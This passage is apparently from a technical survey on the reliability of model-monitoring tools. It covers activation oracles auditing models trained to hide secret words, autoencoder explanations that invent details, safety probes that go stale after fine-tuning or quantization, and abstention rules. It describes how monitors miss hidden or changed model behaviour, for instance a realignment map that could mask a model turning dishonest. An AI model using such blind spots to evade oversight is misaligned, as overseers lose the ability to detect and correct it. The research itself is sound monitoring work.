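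The candidates' total probability before rescaling is only 0.00039 here, which might serve as a warning. But this total is probably also low in many cases where generic words take probability away from a correct answer, and forced choice helps most in those cases. An auditor could add "none of these" as a candidate, but would have to test whether the oracle gives it a sensible probability.

Every target model in the study also had a secret, so the results don't show how confident an oracle would be about a model that hides nothing. An auditor needs to know that before accusing a model of hiding something. The false reports of missing information in Jakkli and colleagues' test are a reason for concern.

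### Confidence on new words and new tasks

The study used one task, so it can't show whether a confidence measure tuned on secret words would also work for hidden goals or deception. As a milder test, Torrielli and colleagues fitted corrections that turn confidence scores into calibrated probabilities, using either a random half of the samples or all the samples for ten of the secret words. They tested each correction on the other half.

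On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen oracle, a logistic correction reduced the calibration error of answer probability to 0.018 with random halves, but only to 0.128 on unseen words. The correction raised the calibration error of agreement on unseen words from 0.061 to 0.094. On the larger Qwen oracle, the corrected error of answer probability was 0.030 in both tests.

Some words are much harder to find than others, which may explain these losses. Using agreement, the Gemma 2 9B oracle found "jump" 63% of the time and never found "wave". If changing the word can make the calibration worse, changing the task could easily do so too. The ranking of answers by confidence might be affected less, and Torrielli and colleagues argue that ranking matters more when auditors don't know what they are looking for, because they can check the most confident answers by hand.

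### Keeping only answers that agree

Bauer and colleagues used agreement between samples to filter answers on the same kind of game. Without a filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would keep 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard roughly 280 right answers. A lower threshold keeps more cases but also more wrong answers.

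The filter can't catch an error that the oracle repeats, because it relies on wrong answers varying from sample to sample. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle which number the target was about to produce in a series of arithmetic problems. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. Agreement between samples could be high even though these answers had nothing to do with the problem.

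Training can also make an oracle worse at reporting what a target represents. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tried to make specialist oracles by training them on targets that were hiding a word. When targets gave hints about their word, an oracle trained on the original model named it in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a target hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a target hiding the same word. A probe could still read the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information was present but missing from the answer. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

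Better training reduces some of these problems. Bauer and colleagues replaced one of the original question sets with questions about how a model's own reasoning continues, chosen so that the preceding text wouldn't give away the answer. This and other changes, such as using activations from five layers at once, raised a score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. Invented answers also became less common as they supplied activations from more tokens, but they report that their improved oracles still gave them frequently.

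### Explanations that can be turned back into activations

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation $h$ in a text $z$ and another to reconstruct the activation from that text alone, as $\hat h(z)$. Both learn to reduce the error $\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$, which provides a built-in check on the description. Like the oracles, this method discards the activation's length, because it first scales every activation to length 1.

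Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error can identify false claims in the descriptions by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Repetition was a more useful sign, as claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more often true. Broad themes were also more reliable than names or details.

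*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more extreme test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The describing model normally begins by learning from descriptions written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. When Claude was told to write false descriptions instead, the finished autoencoder still explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. But a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims as implausible, along with 92.4% of the ordinary version's. Both versions probably explained this much variance partly because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word contributes much of what the reconstruction needs.

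False details may also go unnoticed because of the direction in which they move the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true descriptions with fluent alternatives in which one, two or four claims were false. The true description got the better reconstruction score only 56% to 64% of the time, even though the descriptions were informative enough to identify the right activation among 40 in 95% of cases. A false detail moved the reconstruction almost at right angles to its existing error. If a reconstruction is already off by 10 units, moving it 1 unit at right angles to that error increases the error only to 10.05.

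Researchers disagree about whether more training leads to more invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen instead trained the describing model to narrow the range of activations that fit a text, rather than to reconstruct a single activation. This kept the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, with changes that included using several layers and token positions. But they found that long training can worsen results on some auditing tasks, so a falling reconstruction error doesn't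 guarantee a more reliable tool.

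## When the model changes under the tool

Developers fine-tune deployed models, compress them to save memory and replace them with newer releases. After each of these changes, the same text produces different activations, but a probe fitted to the old model keeps its old weights. If $\phi(x)$ is the old activation for input $x$ and $\phi'(x)$ is the new one, the probe's score changes by

$$w\cdot\delta(x), \qquad \delta(x) = \phi'(x)-\phi(x).$$

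If changing the model shifts the tool's scores by about the same amount for every input, only the threshold fails. If the shift differs between harmful and harmless inputs, the ranking can fail too. Both problems can occur on familiar inputs, so a validity range has to specify the model version as well as the inputs.

### Which updates make probes stale

In the June 2026 benchmark *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan measured how often frozen probes become unreliable, or *stale*. For each of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse.

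Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with less precision. Six used *LoRA*, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with few entries. There were three such corrections, for following instructions, refusing requests and removing personal information from text. Duan tested each one both as a separate adapter and merged into the model's weights. The last update was *QLoRA*, which trains a LoRA correction on a quantized model.

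Six layers and five versions of each probe gave 2,520 completed test cases, or *cells*. In every cell, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan called a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more a *big drop* and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update an *operational failure*.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization with the bitsandbytes library | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
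| Quantization with GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap may exist because quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. But the cells are far from independent. Separate and merged adapters apply the same correction, and almost the same cells failed under both, so the 1,440 LoRA cells contain roughly 720 distinct results, which come from only three corrections on each of two models.

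Probes for personal information degraded most, with big drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. Some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled personal information, which may explain part of the degradation. But fine-tuning on refusals degraded the refusal probes only a little, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe that monitors it.

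A small fall in AUROC can still be serious for a monitor that must avoid false alarms. High-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but a median of almost 12 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probe has $w=(1,0)$, harmful prompts lie around $(2,0)$ and harmless ones lie around $(-2,0)$. If an update rotates all activations by an angle $\theta$, the gap between the two average scores shrinks from 4 to $4\cos\theta$. At 90°, both averages are zero and the probe is useless, although the classes are as far apart as before. A new probe with $w=(0,1)$ would separate them perfectly.

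Duan thinks something like this happened in the benchmark. In 42 cells, probes retrained on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. A recovery of that size would bring a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 back up to about 0.948. The information was therefore still in the activations, but the frozen probe was using the wrong direction.

This may not be true of every kind of training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and retraining the probe raised the score only to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The model may have lost some of the information, or a probe of that kind may no longer be able to read it.

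Even a large rotation can be harmless. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran them unchanged on each model's chat version and on a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC never fell by more than 0.015. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

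The choice of property may also explain why these probes did better than most of Duan's. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous. Duan's refusal probes, which were unusually stable, also used XSTest.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Retesting every probe after every update takes time, so Duan tried to predict the damage before running any test on the updated model. The predictors, mostly combinations of decision trees, used four groups of features:

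- **The setting:** the model, monitor, layer and kind of update.
- **The probe's original performance:** its AUROC, calibration and recall at fixed false positive rates.
- **Signs of fragility:** for example, how far the probe was above the minimum AUROC, and whether the update's purpose was related to the property it monitors.
- **The original geometry:** for example, the size of the probe's weights, the distance between the class averages, and the spread within classes.

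Duan tested the predictors on new situations by leaving out one update, monitor, model or family of updates at a time, and compared them with a lookup table that predicts the average damage in similar cells. The scores below are Spearman correlations between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
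|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Most of the predictable variation comes from simple facts, such as the kind of update, that a lookup table can also use. The predictor's extra accuracy still helps developers decide what to test first. When they can retest only 30% of cells, following the predictor's ranking finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods do.

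The predictor can't replace the tests, because none of its features come from the updated model. Two LoRA updates with the same stated purpose would get identical predictions for a given probe, even if one of them had gone badly wrong.

### Realigning activations without labels

If an update has mainly moved the activations, developers may be able to move them back and keep the old probe. The method has three steps:

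1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and save both activations for each prompt at the probe's layer.
2. Find a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation close to the old activation for the same prompt.
3. Multiply every later activation by $A$ before giving it to the frozen probe $h$, so that its output is $h(A\phi'(x))$.

Duan doesn't specify how to fit $A$. One standard method, which Shire and Kim used in their own tests, is ridge regression:

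$$\min_A \sum_i \|A\phi'(x_i)-\phi(x_i)\|^2 + \lambda\|A\|^2.$$

The last term discourages large entries in $A$. Another method, Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections. In the two-dimensional example, it would rotate the activations back by $\theta$.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the probe's AUROC above 0.70. Under this lenient rule, a probe that fell from 0.855 to 0.69 and recovered only to 0.71 would pass, but the reported recoveries were much better. For personal information, the best realigned AUROC was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The correct pairing of activations mattered, since random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse.

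Realignment requires the old model, or at least its saved activations and the prompts that produced them. It also assumes that the probe should give the same result for a prompt on both models. That is reasonable when the probe detects personal information in a text, because the update doesn't change the text. It is riskier when the probe detects whether the model is lying, since an update may turn an honest model into a dishonest one. A map fitted to prompts where this happened would move the new model's activations towards those of the old, honest model and could hide the change.

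Another approach is to build probes that need less repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* replaces each activation with its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called *anchors*. If an update rotates all activations together, these angles stay the same. In tests on two Qwen2.5 models, probes that used angles from all layers were more robust to quantization and fine-tuning than standard probes. They can still fail on a different model. A probe trained on another model to predict whether answers to mathematics problems would be correct was near chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (AUROC about 0.52), while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.78.

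### When AUROC hides the damage

Duan's criteria consider only how well a probe ranks examples, so they can miss a threshold that no longer works. Shire and Kim tested frozen probes in 18 combinations of a public model update and a dataset. No probe met Duan's criteria for staleness. Yet with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, the actual rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one other.

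In that last case, an update of Mistral 7B's chat version cut recall from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried it on these 18 cases and nine fine-tuned models. The false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes. AUROC was acceptable both before and after realignment.

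Resetting the threshold worked better. In the nine cases tested, running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target, but recall was sometimes lower than before the update.

### Could activation statistics reveal the change?

A frozen probe's output on one input can't show whether the model has changed, because many different activations give the same score. Comparing scores on the same harmless prompts before and after an update is much more informative. Shire and Kim use the mean and standard deviation of these scores, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. If $Q(t)$ is the share of a normal distribution above $t$ and $T$ is the threshold, the estimated change in the false positive rate is

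$$G = \frac{Q\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{Q\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved. For example, suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.5, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2, and the threshold is 2.33. The estimated rate rises from 1% to 6.4%, so the check raises an alarm.

Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the check flagged 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89.8% of the others. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well. A test for any difference between the old and new scores flagged 96.6% of those cases but cleared only 54.3% of the others.

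Statistics that ignore the probe are less useful because the probe's output depends only on how far the activations move along its direction, $w$. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps, safety training had moved the average harmless activation less than twice as far overall as general training had, but more than 50 times as far along $w$. At the worst-affected layer, the false positive rate was 21 times its target after safety training and 1.6 times its target after general training.

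A standard measure of similarity between two models' activations also failed to detect this kind of damage. It never fell below 0.993 out of 1 between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, yet the frozen probe flagged about three times as many harmless prompts on the newer model.

SAE reconstruction error may have the same weakness. Tsatsos describes earlier work in which SAEs trained on base models reconstructed chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse, even though individual features fired in different patterns.

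Even the score check can miss a serious failure, because it uses only harmless prompts. If an update lowers the scores of harmful prompts but not harmless ones, $G$ stays at 1 while recall collapses. Detecting this requires harmful prompts, but developers can reuse the labelled ones they kept from the original tests. Statistics from live traffic are harder to interpret than scores on either stored set, because they may also change when the users change.

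### Evidence from larger models

Duan's models have 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Shire and Kim's have at most 9 billion, so the failure rates may not apply to much larger deployed models. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from larger models in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They fine-tuned models on invented documents, then used probes from the unmodified models to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

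The way developers make an update also affects how well old probes work. When Nutter and colleagues trained the correction on Qwen's base model and then added it to the chat model, the old probes had an AUROC of 0.75 instead of 0.65.

The two models come from different families, so comparing them can't show whether size made the difference. The lower AUROC on Qwen may also be partly due to outdated labels. After direct training on the invented documents, the model gave a 55% probability that Harry Potter was real, up from 1%. A probe that tracks the model's beliefs should then give different answers, which a test that keeps the old labels would count as errors.

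## Turning a warning into a decision to abstain

A high distance or a low confidence has no effect until someone decides how to respond to it. One option is to abstain, which means the tool gives no verdict and the case goes to another check or to a person. Since the 1950s, statisticians and engineers have studied when a predictor should abstain, now mostly under the name *selective prediction*. By their measures, a good detector of unfamiliar inputs can be a poor rule for deciding when to abstain.

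### Chow's rule

Chow worked out the best rule for the simplest case in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the correct label for input $x$, the best verdict is the most probable label, and its chance of being wrong is

$$e(x) = 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

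The expected loss from answering is therefore $e(x)$, and the tool should abstain when $e(x) > c$. If the loss from human review is a tenth of the loss from an error, a two-class probe should abstain whenever its predicted probability is between 0.1 and 0.9.

A monitor's two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) describes the general version of the rule, in which the tool abstains when the expected loss from its best verdict exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose missing a harmful prompt has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a review has a loss of 0.3. If $p$ is the probability that a prompt is harmful, the expected loss is $10p$ for letting it through and $1-p$ for flagging it. The monitor should let prompts through below $p = 0.03$, flag them above $p = 0.7$, and send the rest to a reviewer.

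All of this assumes the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and it proposes a separate threshold for each class. These errors can be large on unfamiliar inputs. In new regulatory domains, for example, the compliance probe's probabilities were off by an average of 15.6 percentage points.

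### Coverage and selective risk

It is also hard to put a price on errors and abstentions. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They avoid prices by describing a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f(x)$ is the verdict and $g(x)$ is 1 if the tool answers and 0 if it abstains. Two numbers then measure its performance:

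$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\; g(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}.$$

Coverage is the share of cases that get a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. The selection function $g$ usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Moving the threshold traces out the *risk-coverage curve*.

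Suppose a tool gives five verdicts which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Keeping only the first verdict gives a risk of 0%. Keeping the first two, three, four and five gives risks of 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%. The average of these five risks, about 20%, approximates the area under the curve, and lower is better. If the two wrong verdicts had come last, the average would have been 13% with the same number of errors.

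*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve. Developers can set a maximum risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise risk. The second suits a team that can review only a limited number of cases a day.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's own algorithm starts from a target error rate. It tries different thresholds on labelled examples, counts the errors among the accepted ones and computes an upper limit on the true error rate. This takes many labels. Even for a single threshold, 100 accepted examples without an error only show that the true rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, abstaining on 21% of the images lowered a classifier's error rate from about 6.5% to 0.92% on the rest. The limit holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled examples. Conformal thresholds,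 covered in the next section, depend on a similar condition.

### Why a perfect detector can be the worse rule

Suppose a tool judges 1,000 cases. It is wrong on 5% of the 900 familiar ones and 30% of the 100 unfamiliar ones, which makes 45 + 30 = 75 errors. The table compares two ways of rejecting 100 cases:

| Rule | Verdicts given | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |
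| Reject the 100 unfamiliar cases | 900 | 45 | 5.0% |
| Reject 100 cases that contain 50 of the errors | 900 | 25 | 2.8% |

The first way of rejecting cases requires a perfect OOD detector, but a mediocre detector could produce the second. The mediocre detector might reject 60 familiar cases and 40 unfamiliar ones, missing 60% of the unfamiliar cases, and still leave only slightly more than half as many errors as the perfect detector.

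In general, if the tool's overall error rate is $R_0$, its coverage is $\phi$ and the error rate among the rejected cases is $e_{\text{rej}}$, then

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{R_0 - (1-\phi)\,e_{\text{rej}}}{\phi}.$$

At a given coverage, only $e_{\text{rej}}$ matters. A perfect OOD detector gets an $e_{\text{rej}}$ of 30% here, and better detection cannot raise it. Rejecting unfamiliar cases is the best possible rule only if the tool is always wrong on them, for example when none of its possible answers is correct.

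### Evidence from image classifiers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how well a perfect out-of-distribution detector would work in practice. Across 54 scenarios, they gave image classifiers pictures from new classes, altered pictures (blurred ones, for example) and pictures with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. Because they knew where every picture came from, they could simulate a detector that rejected all of these pictures and no others.

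When the foreign pictures came from new classes, the classifiers got every one of them wrong. The simulated detector still caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar pictures. It caught a smaller share with the other two kinds of foreign picture, and many of the verdicts it rejected were correct.

It isn't even clear which altered pictures should count as foreign. Changing the brightness by a factor of 2 lowered one classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, and a factor of 4 lowered it to 37.9%. Rejecting every picture altered by a factor of 2 would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one.

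Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which they recommend as the main measure. No method they tested beat the classifier's own top probability across a realistic range of changes in the data. They tested a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 on new varieties of known classes, such as a kind of flower missing from the training data. The average risk was 7.0% with the top probability and 15.8% with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on classes from another dataset, TinyImageNet, where the classifier could not be right (22.2% compared with 25.5%).

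They also found that many of the most confident verdicts have tied top probabilities, because computers round values very close to 1 to exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, storing the transformer's outputs with 64 bits instead of the usual 32 raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. A linear probe can produce the same ties, since a probability of 0.999999998 becomes 1 at 32 bits. Ranking cases by the raw score instead of the probability avoids them.

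The two goals come apart most clearly in medical images. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images that had these additions. The table gives AUROCs for two networks, ResNet18 first and VGG16 second:

| Images | Score | Detecting foreign images | Detecting wrong diagnoses |
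|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Top probability | 0.493 / 0.519 | 0.640 / 0.620 |
| Skin | Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 / 0.725 | 0.621 / 0.578 |
| Breast | Top probability | 0.558 / 0.524 | 0.663 / 0.624 |
| Breast | Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 / 0.725 | 0.527 / 0.522 |

Distance detected the rulers and annotations much better, but on the breast images it was barely better than chance at finding wrong diagnoses. Top probability was better at finding errors, although neither score was good at it. Some of top probability's success was also misleading, because an increased share of the foreign images that passed its filter had a correct diagnosis only because of the ruler or annotation. The classifier could start failing on such images if rulers and annotations stopped coinciding with the correct diagnosis.

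### Question answering on unfamiliar datasets

These studies used image classifiers, most of them small by current standards. For language models, the cleanest comparison is in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* by Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020). They trained BERT to answer questions from SQuAD, then tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from another dataset. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and between 18% and 48% of the others, depending on the dataset.

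The question-answering model's top probability was misleading when SQuAD questions were mixed with questions from another source. At a stated confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its SQuAD answers were right, but only 45% of its answers to the other questions were. A single threshold therefore accepted too many answers from the other source and too few from SQuAD.

Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, which they call a *calibrator*, to predict whether each answer was right. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from a foreign dataset other than the test dataset. They also trained an outlier detector with the same kind of model, features and training data, but with labels for where each question came from instead of whether the answer was right. The table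 gives the share of questions that each method could answer at a required accuracy, averaged over 20 pairs of foreign datasets:

| Abstention rule | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a foreign dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
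| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Changing the training label from whether the answer is right to whether the question is familiar cut coverage by 18 percentage points at 80% accuracy. Nothing else changed, which is strong evidence that the new label caused the drop.

Information about unfamiliarity was still useful as an input to the calibrator. Passage length varies a lot between datasets, so it partly indicates where a question came from. Removing it reduced coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. The calibrator's main benefit was making confidence comparable across sources, and it had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source.

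Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found a further reason not to automatically choose the detector with the highest AUROC. Their model was trained to summarise BBC articles. A classifier trained to tell those articles from general web text detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for a relative Mahalanobis distance. But the classifier gave similar scores to other publishers' news and to casual conversations, while the distance placed that news between the BBC articles and the conversations. A model trained on one publisher's news can probably summarise another's better than a conversation, so the distance may be more useful for deciding when to abstain.

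### Probes that predict errors

A probe can supply the confidence score by predicting from a language model's activations whether the model's answer is right. The abstention rule then depends on a tool that can itself be used outside its validity range. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 sets of features for such probes under matched conditions, using seven datasets of short, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

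The table gives AUROCs for linear probes with four of these feature sets. The first results column averages over five models, while the other two cover only Qwen3-8B, so differences between columns are approximate.

| Features | Same dataset | New dataset, same kind of question | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio: attention to the question relative to the answer so far | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
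| Internal variance: differences between layers, plus the entropy of the token probabilities | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Mahalanobis distance at each layer | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |

Internal variance was clearly worse than the leading features on familiar data but held up best on new kinds of questions. It consists of only three numbers, so a probe trained on it is less able to learn the quirks of a particular dataset. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, which fits this explanation.

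The result for Mahalanobis distance is discouraging, because the reference data consisted only of correct answers. Guérin and colleagues found slight support for this choice. When they removed misclassified training images before fitting one monitor, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. But on a new kind of question, right and wrong answers may both be far from the reference data, in which case the distance can't separate them.

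This table alone is not enough reason to choose internal variance. The ranking of features changed substantially on Gemma 3 12B, and no feature was best everywhere. Two of the three numbers in internal variance were also unstable when used separately. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite rules, with a high value predicting a correct answer in one probe and an error in another.

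Srey and colleagues also tested probes on factual claims in longer texts by Qwen3-8B. A probe trained on 256 labelled claims from a set of biographies had an AUROC of 0.782 on other claims from that set, but averaged 0.620 on eight other sets about subjects such as films and cities. The entropy of the model's token probabilities, which requires no training, scored 0.669 on the first set and averaged 0.682 on the others. A developer who tested only on the first set would have chosen the probe. Part of the probe's decline may come from the labels, because the model that judged the claims could consult reference articles only for the first set.

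Confidence signals that don't use activations have limits too. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model defend an answer while a second challenged its weakest claims. Their system reports an answer only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging, the system reported 77% of its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, and 84.2% of the reported answers were right. Accuracy on the rest was about 30 percentage points lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, weaker pairs of models sometimes accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones.

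### Combining unfamiliarity with confidence

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can't replace a measure of unfamiliarity if it covers only the known classes. Suppose a classifier was trained only on apes and bears, and a picture has a 9% chance of showing an ape, a 1% chance of showing a bear and a 90% chance of showing some other animal. The classifier has to divide all its confidence between apes and bears, so it gives "ape" a probability of $0.09/0.10$, or 90%.

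Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a tool that should reject both likely errors and foreign inputs. Let $e(x)$ be the chance of error if the input is familiar, and let $r(x)$ be the density of foreign inputs at $x$ divided by the density of familiar ones. The tool should abstain when

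$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,e(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,r(x) > c_{\text{in}},$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting a foreign one. Setting $c_{\text{out}} = 0$ gives a version of Chow's rule, and setting $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$ gives pure OOD detection.

If both costs are 0.1, the condition simplifies to $8e(x) + r(x) > 1$. An input with $e = 0.08$ and $r = 0.5$ scores 1.14, so the tool abstains, although neither term alone would exceed 1. The tool therefore needs higher confidence to answer when an input looks more foreign.

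In practice, nobody knows the density of foreign inputs, so developers replace $r(x)$ with an OOD score and have to choose its weight, as Feng and colleagues did for MOOD's combined score. Anthony and Kamnitsas instead applied two filters, first Mahalanobis distance and then top probability. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and included fewer foreign images. But two filters reject more cases than one, and Anthony and Kamnitsas didn't compare the combination with a single, stricter filter at the same coverage.

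Narasimhan and colleagues' rule has another drawback for interpretability tools. It charges the same cost for every foreign input the tool accepts, even if the verdict is correct. If the aim is to avoid wrong verdicts, Chow's rule still applies, but with a chance of error that takes both sources into account:

$$P(\text{error} \mid x) = \big(1-u(x)\big)\,e(x) + u(x)\,e_{\text{new}}(x).$$

Here $u(x)$ is the probability that the input comes from an unfamiliar source, and $e_{\text{new}}(x)$ is the tool's chance of error if it does. Suppose $u = 0.9$ and $e = 0.02$. MOOD's guard model missed 53.7% of jailbreaks. Using that rate for $e_{\text{new}}$ gives a 49% chance of error, so the monitor should abstain. The guard model made no mistakes on the harmless Swahili conversations. Setting $e_{\text{new}}$ to 0 gives a 0.2% chance of error, so the monitor should answer. A distance score can help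 estimate $u$ but not $e_{\text{new}}$.

Kamath and colleagues' calibrator estimates the overall chance of error directly, using labels from a foreign dataset other than the one it is tested on. It worked best when the two datasets were similar. Training it on either of two datasets built from web search results helped on the other, but no dataset helped much with questions that require several steps of reasoning. When labelled examples from the test source were available, adding them to BERT's training data and using its top probability worked better than training a calibrator on them.

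*SCOD* (2024) proposes minimising a weighted sum of the selective risk on familiar inputs and the share of unfamiliar inputs that the tool accepts. Developers can do this without knowing how common unfamiliar inputs will be, but the error rate users see still depends on it. If the unfamiliar share in the earlier example rises from 10% to 50%, the tool's overall error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. Rejecting all the unfamiliar inputs would lower the error rate to 5% on those the tool still accepts, but half of all inputs would then need another check.

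## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

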